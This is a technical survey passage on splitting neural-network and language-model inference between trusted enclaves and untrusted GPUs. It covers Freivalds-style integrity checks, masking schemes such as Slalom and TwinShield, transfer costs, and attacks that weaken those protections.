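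### How much faster checking is

Tramèr and Boneh timed Freivalds' algorithm inside an SGX enclave on one thread of a desktop CPU, with enough repetitions for 40 bits of soundness. For square matrices with up to 2,048 rows, checking a product was 4 to 8 times as fast as computing it.

This is much less than the operation counts suggest. At 2,048 rows, the product takes about 340 times as many multiplications as two repetitions of the test. The likely reason is that the test spends most of its time fetching data, all of which SGX has to decrypt. The test uses each number it loads only once or twice, while a matrix product uses each one thousands of times. On the same CPU outside SGX, checking became 10 to 100 times as fast as computing the product as the matrices grew.

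Inside SGX, checking a product loses its speed advantage over computing it when the matrices are larger. Three matrices with 2,048 rows take up about 50 MB in single precision, which fits in the enclave, but with 4,096 rows they take up about 200 MB. The operating system then has to move encrypted pages in and out, whether the enclave is computing the product or only checking it. The preprocessed check avoids much of this paging because it never loads *W*.

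Convolutions gain the most from preprocessing. Checking a 3 × 3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels takes about two multiplications per output number, while computing the convolution takes 2,304. MobileNet gains less because many of its layers filter each channel separately, which takes only nine multiplications per output number. The check can't use many fewer than two, so it saves less work on layers that do little arithmetic.

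### Floating-point answers

This check depends on exact integer arithmetic. In floating point, two honest GPUs can return different answers because rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition. For example, single precision cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A GPU splits long sums among many threads, and the order varies between GPU models and sometimes between runs. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of Nvidia GPU and found typical differences between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Differences this small are harmless to the network, but they would make an exact test reject honest answers.

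*Slalom* avoids the problem by converting every input and weight to an integer. This conversion stops working once the GPU also computes non-linear functions. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, 2026) let an untrusted GPU compute the exponentials in a language model's attention step, which weights the earlier words of a text. The results are real numbers, which the GPU then uses in another matrix product. Chen and colleagues check that product with the method of Ji and colleagues, and the exponentials with a separate test.

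Ji and colleagues draw the numbers in *s* from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and accept a product if every entry of (*C* − *AB*)*s* is within a tolerance ε of zero. Take one row of the error matrix *C* − *AB*, and let σ be its length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A weighted sum of independent normal numbers is also normal, so this row's entry in the result has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It falls within the tolerance with probability

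2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal number is below *z*. Taking σ from the row with the largest error gives an upper limit on the chance of accepting the whole matrix. Each further test with a new *s* multiplies the limit by the same factor.

| Size of the largest row error (σ) | Chance of passing one test, at most | Chance of passing ten tests, at most |
|---|---|---|
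| Half the tolerance | 95% | 63% |
| Equal to the tolerance | 68% | 2.2% |
| 3 times the tolerance | 26% | 1 in 680,000 |
| 10 times the tolerance | 8% | 1 in 97 billion |

With exact arithmetic and a tolerance of zero, the probability of a wrong product passing would be zero. In practice, the tolerance has to be large enough to allow for rounding errors in correct results. Chen and colleagues set it at twice the largest deviation they saw in honest runs and repeated the test ten times. On Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, checking this product was 11.4 times as fast as recomputing it while the model read a 6,000-token prompt, and 13.8 times as fast while it generated text.

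### What an attacker can change within the tolerance

The exact test shows that an answer is almost certainly right, but the Gaussian test shows only that it is probably close. An attacker can make any change well below the tolerance with little risk of detection.

Chen and colleagues corrupted the GPU's results in 1,000 trials for each check. The enclave caught every case and didn't reject any of 1,000 honest runs. But they changed randomly chosen numbers by about 1%, and Ji and colleagues likewise designed their test for hardware faults. A deliberate attacker would make much smaller changes and choose the ones that affect the output most.

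Yao and colleagues tested an attacker of this kind, who knows the whole model and the permitted error at every step, and uses gradients to search for small changes that together produce a different prediction. With error limits derived from worst-case rounding theory, the attack succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts on BERT-large, a text classifier. With tighter, probabilistic limits, it failed on BERT-large but still succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on the language model Qwen3-8B. With limits based on measured differences between GPUs, it never succeeded, even after Yao and colleagues tripled the limits.

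This is encouraging but not conclusive for measured tolerances like Chen and colleagues'. *TAO* limits the distribution of errors across individual numbers, whereas the Gaussian test limits only the length of a whole row's error. If a row has 128 numbers and honest rounding changes each by 10⁻⁵, its error has a length of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. An attacker could put all of that error into one number, changing it by about 11 times the normal amount, and the Gaussian test would be no more likely to detect it.

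Reusing the secret vector *s* is also riskier when the test allows a tolerance. In the exact test, false answers practically never pass, so the attacker learns almost nothing from the results. With a tolerance, *s* can determine whether an error close to the limit passes, so each attempt with such an error reveals something about *s*. Chen and colleagues draw their vectors in advance and keep them for later tokens, which makes it more important to stop after a failure.

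Exact arithmetic is still an option when the GPU computes only linear layers, even for very large models. *Maverick* converts the inputs to integers again before each multiplication and works modulo a 31-bit prime, while the client computes the non-linear functions in floating point. Merbaum and colleagues found that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and by 0.2% for a version of Llama 4 with 400 billion parameters. The drawback of this exact approach is that the trusted side has to compute attention itself.

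## When offloading pays: the costs of crossing the boundary

Masking and checking take far less arithmetic than multiplying by the weights, but the enclave also has to send each layer's input to the GPU, wait, and bring the answer back. Partitioning is worthwhile only if all of this takes less time than the enclave would need to do the work alone, and enclaves have become much faster since 2018.

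### The break-even condition

For a single layer, offloading saves time if

masking + transfer + GPU multiplication + unmasking + checking + non-linear step < the whole layer in the enclave.

For a layer that multiplies by a full matrix, these times grow as follows.

| Cost | Grows with | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Inputs | Slow, encrypted enclave memory |
| Transfer | Inputs plus outputs | A slow link, or many separate exchanges |
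| GPU multiplication | Inputs times outputs | Double-precision arithmetic |
| Unmasking | Outputs | Fetching and decrypting stored unblinding factors |
| Checking | Inputs plus outputs | Repeating the test for greater certainty |
| Non-linear step | Outputs | Costly functions such as exponentials |
| Whole layer in the enclave | Inputs times outputs | Weights that do not fit in protected memory |

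Wide layers benefit most from offloading because the multiplication grows much faster than the overhead as layers get wider. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes 16.8 million multiplications, and 8,192 numbers cross the boundary, which is 2,048 multiplications per number transferred. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs takes only 32 multiplications per number, and the enclave might finish it before the GPU could receive the masked input and return the result.

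The enclave has to compute the non-linear step with or without offloading, so that step does not affect whether offloading is faster, but it does limit the speedup. Non-linear functions took up about 1.5% of VGG16's computation, so even if everything else took no time, the speedup could not exceed about 67x.

The enclave and the GPU have to be in the same machine because so much data passes between them. For VGG16, 22.7 million numbers cross the boundary for each image, or about 91 MB at four bytes each. Tramèr and Boneh note that this much traffic would be prohibitive between distant computers. They accept it because protocols with less communication give the GPU far more work. They took the idea of pairing a slow trusted chip with a fast untrusted one from Riad Wahby and colleagues (2016), who used general-purpose proofs of correctness. That arrangement broke even only if the untrusted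 chip's technology was more than two decades ahead of the trusted chip's.

Each exchange also takes some minimum time, however little data it carries. *SecureInfer* (2025), a design that keeps the sensitive parts of a language model in an SGX enclave, reports 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds to move one array of numbers from the GPU to the CPU. At that rate, moving 100 arrays per token would take 20 to 30 milliseconds. The design was still 4.7 times as fast as the TEE alone, but took about twice as long as the GPU alone.

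*Amulet* (2025), a scheme for protecting models on users' devices, isolates the time added by crossing the boundary in a comparison with TSQP. The two schemes took about the same time on linear layers because both use the GPU for them. TSQP was much slower on non-linear layers because it has to move their inputs into the TEE, while *Amulet* leaves them on the GPU.

### *Slalom*'s speedups

Tramèr and Boneh tested *Slalom* on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-6700 and an Nvidia TITAN XP GPU, using a single CPU thread for the enclave. They classified ImageNet photographs with VGG16, MobileNet and several ResNets, and compared *Slalom* with running the same network entirely in the enclave. This baseline was already at least a hundred times as fast as purely cryptographic systems such as Gazelle and SafetyNets. Tramèr and Boneh wrote their own library because enclaves cannot use most operating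 system features, which makes it hard to run a standard framework such as TensorFlow inside one. Outside SGX, the library was about as fast as TensorFlow on a CPU, so poor software alone does not explain why the baseline was slow.

| Network | Speedup with integrity only | Speedup with integrity and privacy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet, standard | 3.6 | Not reported |
| MobileNet, fused | 6.4 | 4.1 |
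| ResNets, 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 | 4.4 to 9.0 |

The paper's headline range for integrity, 6 to 20, leaves out the standard MobileNet.

MobileNet gains least because its designers had already removed most of the arithmetic that *Slalom* could offload. In an ordinary 3 × 3 convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels, each output number takes 9 × 512, or 4,608, multiplications. Two numbers cross the boundary for each output, one in each direction, so there are 2,304 multiplications per crossing. MobileNet splits this convolution into two steps. It filters each channel separately, which takes 9 multiplications per number, and then combines the channels at each pixel, which takes 512, for a total of 521. But the network applies a non-linear function between the steps, so the data has to return to the enclave halfway and four numbers cross instead of two. This leaves about 130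 multiplications per crossing, 18 times fewer than in the ordinary convolution.

The fused version of MobileNet omits the function between two steps, so the GPU can compute them together and the enclave can check them together. The number of values crossing the boundary falls from 10.5 million to 6.7 million per image, and the speedup for integrity rises from 3.6x to 6.4x.

The ResNets show the same effect. The versions with 18 and 34 layers use 3 × 3 convolutions, while the deeper ones mostly use 1 × 1 convolutions, which do a ninth as much arithmetic per number, so offloading them saves less. Adding layers of the same kind usually increased the speedup, because the added layers had the most channels.

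VGG16's weights did not fit in the enclave, but the memory limit does not seem to explain most of its large gain. Tramèr and Boneh repeated the test on the same CPU outside SGX, where that limit did not apply. The speedup with integrity only was almost unchanged at 19.5, while the speedup with privacy as well fell from 10.7 to 8.1. The main text describes *Slalom*'s improvements as even higher outside SGX, but of these figures only MobileNet's speedup for integrity rose, from 6.4 to as much as 8.9.

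### How much of the GPU's speed is left unused

These speedups are relative to the enclave alone, which is slow. For MobileNet, a speedup of 3.6 raises the enclave's 16 images a second to about 58, only 6% of the unprotected GPU's 900. On VGG16, the private and checked version reached a larger share of the GPU's speed, but still at most about a fifth, because the GPU was more than 50 times as fast as the enclave on that network too.

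The GPU accounted for at most 10% of *Slalom*'s running time. Most of the rest was spent on masking, unmasking and checking inside the enclave. An infinitely fast GPU would therefore have raised throughput by at most about 11%, whereas a faster enclave would have helped a great deal.

Tramèr and Boneh gained little from using more threads in SGX. An SGX enclave cannot create threads, so they ran several images through the network at the same time. On an ordinary quad-core CPU, four threads gave nearly four times the throughput. In SGX, VGG16 did not get any faster, probably because each thread needed its own memory and together they exceeded the enclave's memory limit. The much smaller MobileNet gained less than 50%. This was true whether the enclave computed the network itself or only checked the GPU's results. A single-threaded baseline was therefore fair for SGX in 2018, but it is a poor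 guide to performance on later hardware.

Like the speedups, *Slalom*'s energy estimate covers only the online phase. Tramèr and Boneh point out that an operator could also raise throughput by buying more SGX processors, so they compare the energy used per image. Their GPU drew 85 watts and their CPU 30. They charge *Slalom* for the GPU only during the 10% of the time when it is working:

10% × 85 + 90% × 30 = 35.5 watts.

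*Slalom* has 4 to 20 times the throughput of the enclave alone and is an estimated 3.4 to 17.1 times as energy-efficient. The GPU alone was at least 18 times as energy-efficient as the enclave. The estimate for *Slalom* assumes that other programs use the GPU whenever *Slalom* does not, and it leaves out the energy used to prepare the masks. Including that energy could cancel most or all of the saving for private inference, because the enclave would use roughly the energy of a full run before each image arrived. The estimate for integrity alone is not affected, because the enclave prepares its check only once for each model.

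### From a confidential VM to the GPU

Chen and colleagues describe how data moves from a confidential VM to an untrusted GPU under Intel TDX. The VM has private memory, which outside devices cannot read, and unprotected shared memory, which it uses to exchange data with them. The CPU first copies the data from private to shared memory. The data then travels over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its expansion cards, into the GPU's own memory. Results return by the same route in reverse.

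Chen and colleagues measured both steps on a cloud machine with 16 virtual CPU cores and an Nvidia H20, a data-centre GPU. The copy between private and shared memory ran at up to 32 GB a second on one thread, and the transfer between shared memory and the GPU ran at about 15 GB a second. Done one after the other, the two steps take 31 + 67 = 98 milliseconds per gigabyte, or about 10 GB a second. At that rate, VGG16's 91 MB would take about 9 milliseconds, so a service that handled one image at a time could not exceed about 110 images a second, however fast its processors were. Chen and colleagues' system hides some of this delay by copying one block of data while the GPU works on another.

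The second step is slower than the PCIe hardware allows. On an ordinary computer, a program can pin memory, which stops the operating system from moving it and lets the GPU read it directly. But in the TDX machine, the program could not pin the shared memory for the GPU. Chen and colleagues cite measurements by Yoshi Sato and colleagues (2025) in which unpinned transfers under TDX reached 50 to 75% of the speed of pinned ones.

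Server CPUs can read their own memory at up to 500 GB a second, more than 30 times the rate of the link to the GPU. The weights don't have to cross the link repeatedly, because the GPU can keep a copy from the start. Data that originates in the TEE is worth sending only if the GPU will do a lot of arithmetic on it.

### Faster enclaves

Much of what slowed the enclave in *Slalom*'s tests no longer applies. A confidential VM can have terabytes of protected memory, so large networks fit without paging, and its software can use many threads. Recent Intel server processors also have Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), instructions that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. *DualPace* (2026), a system that splits language model inference between CPUs and GPUs, cites measurements of 20 trillion operations a second with AMX on Sapphire Rapids processors, up to 4.5 times the rate of the older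 vector instructions, and 40 trillion on the later Granite Rapids, up to 9 times the older rate. In its own tests on two large matrix products from Llama-3.1-8B, an Nvidia RTX 4090 was nearly 100 times as fast as a 12-core CPU without AMX, but only about 10 times as fast with it.

The benefit of AMX, the CPU's matrix instructions, depends on how many inputs the CPU processes together. *DECA* (2025), which proposes a chip design for speeding up language models on CPUs, explains that each core's matrix unit takes up to 16 rows of input at a time, and an operation takes 16 cycles however many rows it has. A single token therefore uses a sixteenth of the unit's capacity. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that AMX inside TDX improved performance by 1 to 4% for small batches and by hundreds of percent for large ones.

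These improvements mostly help the enclave-only alternative. AMX speeds up the multiplications that a split would send to the GPU, but not the link between the enclave and the GPU. It works on 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers, so it cannot directly handle the 24-bit values in *Slalom*'s masks and checks. Masking and checking do benefit from more memory and more threads, but the break-even point has still moved against offloading. Chrapek and colleagues ran whole language models in CPU TEEs and lost roughly 10% of throughput or less. They note that earlier designs had split their models because TEEs were slow.

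The gap between CPUs and GPUs remains large, though, and *SpliTEE* shows that splitting a model can still speed up inference. With Llama-3.2-3B and batches of 15 prompts, inference took 14 times as long in a TDX virtual machine as on the GPU. It took 13 times as long on the same CPU without TDX, so nearly all of the difference came from the processor rather than the protection. Splitting the model between TDX and the GPU without masks made inference only about twice as fast as TDX alone. Masks added 8 to 9% to the running time, and inference then took 8.4 times as long as on the GPU alone. An adapted version of *Slalom* took almost 5 seconds longer than the masked split for 800 tokens.

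*SpliTEE*'s speedup of about 2 is much smaller than *Slalom*'s 4 to 11. The masks cannot be the main reason, since the unmasked split was hardly faster. The speedup is smaller partly because *SpliTEE* keeps one of the three large matrices in each feed-forward block inside the TEE, as the masks for it would need too much storage and cause too much rounding error. Offloading this matrix too might increase the speedup. The results were somewhat better for Qwen3-4B, where 800 tokens took almost 83 seconds in TDX and at most 36 seconds with the protected split.

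Splitting the computation can be slower than running it all inside the TEE. Chen and colleagues tested a *Slalom*-style split, with checks but no masks, on four language models that each generated 10,000 tokens. They limited the GPU's store of data about earlier tokens to 2,000 tokens, so data about the rest had to cross the boundary again for every new token. All four models took longer per token with the split than entirely inside the TEE.

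## Why attention breaks the simple scheme

*Slalom*'s masks work because one factor in every multiplication, the weight matrix, is known before the input arrives. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, include a step called attention, in which both matrices being multiplied depend on the user's text. The enclave therefore has no fixed matrix to use in preparing its masks for this step. Attention also moves far more data than an image classifier does.

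### How attention works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3-8B). The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step combines information from different tokens, then a feed-forward step processes each token separately.

For attention, the model multiplies each token's list by three weight matrices to get three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens to decide how much of each token's value to use. If the queries, keys and values are the rows of matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the formula is

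Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*,

where *d* is the length of a query and *K*ᵀ is *K* with its rows and columns exchanged. For *n* tokens, *QK*ᵀ has *n* rows and *n* columns. Each entry is a score, the dot product of one token's query and another token's key. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the row's total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by *V* then gives a weighted average of the values.

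Models that generate text set the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so a token cannot use the tokens after it. They also run several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and *d* is 128.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once and computes the full *n* × *n* matrix of scores for every head. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token has only one query per head, but the model must compare it with the keys of all earlier tokens and average their values. The model stores these keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows with each token.

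### Fixed weights and secret factors

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) divides a transformer's multiplications into projections, which multiply the tokens by the model's weights, and token-to-token products, which don't involve the weights. The token-to-token products are *QK*ᵀ and the product of the attention scores with *V*, and the computation they require grows with the square of the text's length.

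*Slalom*'s protocol works unchanged for projections. A Llama layer has seven of them: four for attention (query, key, value and output) and three for the feed-forward step. The query, key and value projections share an input, so one mask can cover all three. After the last layer, one more projection scores every token in the vocabulary.

Projections also account for most of the arithmetic. In Llama-3-8B's layers, they take about 7 billion multiplications per token. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, the two token-to-token products add about 1.6 billion per token, or 18% of the total. If the enclave computed those products itself and everything else took no time, the speedup would be at most about 5.4 times. Skipping the scores for later tokens would raise that limit to about 10. The corresponding limit for VGG16 was 67.

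### The four terms

Suppose the enclave masks the queries with a random matrix *R* and the keys with a random matrix *S*. The GPU multiplies the masked matrices and returns

(*Q* + *R*)(*K* + *S*)ᵀ = *QK*ᵀ + *QS*ᵀ + *RK*ᵀ + *RS*ᵀ.

The enclave wants the first term and has to subtract the other three.

| Term | Can the enclave compute it in advance? | Multiplications per head |
|---|---|---|
| *QK*ᵀ | No; this is the result it wants | *n*²*d* |
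| *QS*ᵀ | No, because it depends on the queries | *n*²*d* |
| *RK*ᵀ | No, because it depends on the keys | *n*²*d* |
| *RS*ᵀ | Yes | *n*²*d* |

The two cross terms, *QS*ᵀ and *RK*ᵀ, each take as many multiplications as *QK*ᵀ. An enclave that computed them itself would do twice the work of computing *QK*ᵀ directly.

In an example with single numbers, the query is 3, the key is 5, and their respective masks are 20 and 30. The GPU multiplies 23 by 35 and returns 805. To recover 15, the enclave has to subtract 3·30 = 90, 20·5 = 100 and 20·30 = 600. It can compute only the 600 in advance.

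The enclave cannot safely send the masks to the GPU to have it compute the cross terms, because the GPU could then unmask the data. If the GPU had *S*, it could multiply it by *Q* + *R*, and the enclave could subtract *RS*ᵀ from the result to get *QS*ᵀ. But the GPU already has *K* + *S*, so it could also subtract *S* and read the keys. In the example, it would compute 35 − 30 = 5. Adding a further mask to *S* does not help, because the result would then contain a new cross term, the product of *Q* and the further mask.

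The KV cache does not solve this problem either. Cached keys never change, so the enclave could mask each one once and leave the masked copy on the GPU. But for each new query *q*, the enclave would still need to compute *qS*ᵀ to remove the mask *S*, which takes as many multiplications as computing *qK*ᵀ.

Cryptographers have a standard method for multiplying two secrets, which Donald Beaver introduced in 1991. A Beaver triple consists of two random matrices and their product, here *R*, *S* and *RS*ᵀ. Let *D* = *Q* + *R* and *E* = *K* + *S*, which anyone may see. Then

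*QK*ᵀ = *DE*ᵀ − *DS*ᵀ − *RE*ᵀ + *RS*ᵀ.

Each of the middle terms now has one public factor and one secret mask. Two servers can compute them if each holds a random share of the masks, so that *S* = *S*₁ + *S*₂ and neither share alone reveals anything about *S*. One server computes *DS*₁ᵀ, the other computes *DS*₂ᵀ, and the results add up to *DS*ᵀ.

This method is private only if the two servers do not pool their shares. Two GPUs in a machine with one owner do not meet that condition. The enclave could act as the second server, but it would then have to do full-sized multiplications with its own shares. Each product also needs a new *RS*ᵀ computed in advance, which again takes *n*²*d* multiplications.

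### Exponentials and traffic

Softmax gives the enclave more work than the non-linear step in an image classifier, which is usually one comparison per number. Softmax needs an exponential for every attention score, and with a 6,000-token prompt, each layer of Llama-3-8B has 1.15 billion scores (32 heads × 6,000 × 6,000).

In a *Slalom*-style split, the GPU computes the scores, the enclave applies softmax, and the GPU multiplies the resulting weights by *V*. The scores for one layer take up 2.3 GB in 16-bit numbers. At the 15 GB a second that Chen and colleagues measured for their link to the GPU, they take about 0.15 seconds to reach the CPU, and the weights take just as long to go back. Over 32 layers, this adds up to about 10 seconds. Copying the data between private and shared memory would add almost 5 seconds unless the system did it at the same time. Leaving out the scores for later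 tokens would halve both figures. (An unprotected GPU has no such traffic, and its software usually fuses the steps so that it never stores the full matrix of scores.)

A longer prompt does not make the transfer more worthwhile. Computing each score takes 128 multiplications, and applying its weight to *V* takes another 128. Two numbers cross the boundary for each score, so attention performs 128 multiplications per number transferred, whatever the length of the prompt. A projection with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs 2,048 multiplications per number transferred.

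Chen and colleagues timed this kind of split on Llama-3-8B. As the prompt grew from 1,000 to 6,000 tokens, transfers and the softmax in the TEE came to take up much of the attention time. The two processors also spent long periods waiting for each other.

In decoding, the problem is the KV cache. Llama-3-8B stores 65,536 numbers per token, or 131 KB, so the cache for 10,000 tokens takes up 1.3 GB. A GPU that serves many users may not have room for all their caches, and whatever doesn't fit stays in the TEE's memory. If the GPU holds the data for 2,000 of the 10,000 tokens, sending the data for the other 8,000 over the link takes about 70 milliseconds, and this has to be repeated for every new token. A server CPU that reads its own memory at 500 GB a second could read the same data in about 2 milliseconds.

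### Masks for every token

Even for projections, a language model uses up masks much faster than an image classifier. The enclave must store one unblinding number for each output of each projection.

| Projections in Llama-3-8B | Outputs per token |
|---|---|
| Query, key, value and output | 10,240 per layer |
| Feed-forward (three matrices) | 32,768 per layer |
| All 32 layers | 1,376,256 |
| Vocabulary scores | 128,256 |
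| Total | 1,504,512 |

The 1.5 million numbers for each token take up 6 MB at four bytes each, so nine tokens need as much storage as one VGG16 image. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs 6 GB. A prompt of 6,000 tokens needs 33 GB, which is slightly less per token because the model computes vocabulary scores only for the last token of the prompt. Preparing this single-use data takes the enclave about 7.5 billion multiplications per token.

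Masking the attention scores would need far more storage, because *RS*ᵀ has one entry for every score. For a single 6,000-token prompt, it would take up 147 GB across the 32 layers.

*SpliTEE* suggests storing spare masks encrypted on an untrusted disk, much as *Slalom* does with its unblinding factors, while a separate process keeps making more.

During decoding, the projections themselves transfer only about 2.4 million numbers per token, but in many small pieces. The enclave has to exchange data with the GPU four times per layer and once more at the end, or 129 times per token. At *SecureInfer*'s 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds per array, the transfers back to the enclave alone would take 26 to 39 milliseconds per token.

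### Hiding the masks among the data

In *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEE and Crypto-protected Accelerators*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to compute the cross terms on the GPU without revealing the masks. They do this because they found that, with the projections on the GPU, the attention products and softmax left in the TEE took up over 60% of the running time.

In TwinShield, the enclave chooses two secret numbers, *a* and *b*. It stacks the scaled mask *aR* below *Q* + *R* and shuffles the rows. It places *bS*ᵀ beside (*K* + *S*)ᵀ and shuffles the columns. The GPU multiplies the two enlarged matrices without data identifying which rows and columns are masks. The enclave undoes the shuffling in the product to get four blocks. The table continues the earlier example with *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and arithmetic modulo 101.

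| Block | Calculation | Result | After removing *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*Q* + *R*)(*K* + *S*)ᵀ | 23·35 | 98 | 98 |
| *b*(*Q* + *R*)*S*ᵀ | 23·90 | 50 | 84 |
| *aR*(*K* + *S*)ᵀ | 40·35 | 87 | 94 |
| *abRS*ᵀ | 40·90 | 65 | 95 |

The enclave subtracts the second and third numbers in the last column from the first and adds the fourth, getting 98 − 84 − 94 + 95 = 15. This takes only a few operations per score. The GPU does four times the usual multiplications, which it can easily handle. Because the GPU also computes *RS*ᵀ, the enclave has almost nothing to prepare.

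This increases traffic, because the accelerator returns four blocks instead of one. For Llama-3-8B and 6,000 tokens, the four blocks would contain 4.6 billion numbers per layer, or 18 GB at four bytes each. At 15 GB a second, transferring them for all 32 layers would take about 39 seconds. Xue and colleagues tested complete models on much shorter texts, of up to 256 tokens.

For softmax, TwinShield uses the identity *e*ˣ = *e*ˣ⁻ʳ · *e*ʳ. The enclave draws a random *r* for each score *x* and computes *e*ʳ in advance. The GPU computes *e*ˣ⁻ʳ, and the enclave multiplies the two exponentials, sums each row and divides by the sum. Xue and colleagues found that exponentials accounted for 92.9% of the time that softmax took in the TEE, so this removes most of the online work. As with *Slalom*'s masks, though, the work moves to an earlier phase. For 256 tokens, preparation took 5.8 milliseconds and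 the online phase took 1.3 milliseconds.

The privacy of this step is doubtful. Xue and colleagues treat *x* − *r* as a secret share, which hides *x* completely if *r* is uniform modulo a prime. But the identity holds only in ordinary arithmetic, so it fails when *x* − *r* wraps around. With their prime and 8 fractional bits, *r* could also be as large as 32,768, while double precision overflows at about *e*⁷¹⁰. A working version therefore has to draw *r* from a narrow range, and the masked score then leaks some information about *x*, as floating-point masks generally do.

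*SpliTEE* also objects to the scheme for the attention products. It calls the combination of scaling and shuffling ad hoc and open to algebraic attacks, and points out that Xue and colleagues give no security proof for it. They do estimate its security level at about 13,471 bits for 128 tokens and an 8-bit scaling number, mainly by counting the possible orders of the shuffled rows.

An attacker needs only one masked query, *q* + *r*, and the matching scaled mask, *ar*, not the whole order. Dividing the scaled mask by *a* and subtracting the result from the masked query leaves *q*. With 128 tokens, the GPU receives 256 rows, which form 65,280 ordered pairs. With 256 possible values of *a*, there are 16.7 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can try quickly. The right ones are easy to recognise because real queries consist of small numbers, while a wrong combination gives numbers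 scattered up to 16.8 million. The basic version of the scheme therefore provides about 24 bits of security against this attack.

TwinShield offloads about 87% of the computation. Xue and colleagues report speedups of 4.0x to 6.1x with an SGX enclave and an Nvidia A40 GPU, including the time for integrity checks.

| Model | TEE alone | Projections on the GPU | TwinShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (image classifier) | 0.713 s | 0.523 s | 0.188 s |
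| BERT (text classifier) | 1.294 s | 0.886 s | 0.216 s |
| CLIP (images and text) | 1.972 s | 1.298 s | 0.363 s |
| LLaMA-7B (language model) | 113.4 s | 75.3 s | 18.6 s |

The headline speedups compare TwinShield with the TEE alone (3.8 times for ViT, calculated from the times in the table). TwinShield was 2.8 to 4.1 times as fast as a split that offloads only the projections. Quantization reduced accuracy by up to 1.9%.

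These gains are probably due in part to slow attention code in the enclave. The BERT test used 128 tokens, and at that length the attention products make up less than 3% of the model's multiplications. Yet moving them to the GPU saved 0.32 seconds, a quarter of the TEE's total time. Moving softmax saved another 0.35 seconds, or about 150 nanoseconds per exponential, which is slow for a modern CPU. With better enclave code, offloading attention would save less time on short texts.

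*Amulet* shuffles the tokens instead of adding masks to the scores. Reordering the rows of *Q* and *K* reorders the scores and the softmax weights without changing their values, so *Amulet* leaves softmax on the GPU. This exposes every attention weight to the GPU, although not directly which tokens it belongs to.

### Checking attention without hiding it

VeriAttn, a system by Chen and colleagues, protects integrity but not privacy. The GPU receives the queries, keys and values unmasked and computes the scores, the exponentials and the product with *V*. The enclave checks the results, adds up the exponentials in each row and does the final division. The system could suit a user who needs a correct answer but does not mind the operator reading the prompt.

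Freivalds' algorithm cannot check exponentials, since they are not a matrix product. VeriAttn uses the fact that a logarithm turns them back into scores. For each score *sᵢ*, the enclave draws a secret whole number *aᵢ* between 1 and some maximum *N*. If the GPU's answers *yᵢ* are correct, then

log(*y*₁^*a*₁ · *y*₂^*a*₂ · …) = *a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + ….

If the scores are 1, 2 and 3 and the secret numbers are 2, 1 and 3, the right side is 2 + 2 + 9 = 13. The correct exponentials are 2.718, 7.389 and 20.086. Multiplying their logarithms by the secret numbers and adding the results makes the left side 13 as well. If the GPU makes the last exponential 1% too large, the left side becomes 13.03.

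The enclave can run this test without computing the individual scores. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, so the enclave can combine the keys into one weighted sum, *a*₁*k*₁ + *a*₂*k*₂ + …, and take a single dot product with the query. The test therefore checks both *QK*ᵀ and the exponentials. For a 6,000-token prompt, it needs one logarithm per row instead of up to 6,000 exponentials. With a prompt of that length on Qwen3-14B, the test took 0.12 seconds, while recomputing took 2.34 seconds.

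An attacker can try to make two errors cancel. Doubling one exponential and halving another leaves the left side unchanged if their secret numbers are equal, which happens with probability 1/*N*. Chen and colleagues include this case in their bound and repeat the test ten times in their experiments. TwinShield uses a similar test with secret numbers from ranges as small as 1 to 2 or 1 to 3, because larger numbers require more multiplications. With only two possible values, a cancelling pair of errors passes half the time. The masks do not prevent this, because a factor that the GPU puts into its answer remains after the enclave removes the mask.

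For the product with *V*, VeriAttn uses the Gaussian version of Freivalds' check, which tolerates rounding errors.

VeriAttn removes one of the two large transfers in prefill. The scores no longer go to the enclave and return as weights, but the exponentials must still go there for checking, at 2.3 GB per layer in the Llama example. To hide some of the transfer delay, VeriAttn divides the heads into blocks, so the CPU can copy the next block while the GPU computes the current one. Within each block, it divides the exponentials into groups of rows, so the enclave can check the first rows before the GPU has finished the last. For prompts longer than 3,000 tokens, Chen and colleagues used 8 blocks and 32 groups. On short prompts, dividing the work this finely added more time than it saved.

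In decoding, the GPU and the TEE share the work. The GPU handles the cached tokens in its own memory and some of those from the TEE, and the TEE handles the rest where they are. Each side computes a sum of weighted values, *U*, and a sum of exponentials, *Z*. The combined output is

(*U*_GPU + *U*_TEE) / (*Z*_GPU + *Z*_TEE),

which is the same as attention over the whole cache. In a test where the entire cache started out in the TEE's memory, the best results usually came from sending 40 to 60% of it to the GPU. This was up to 1.7 times as fast as sending all of it.

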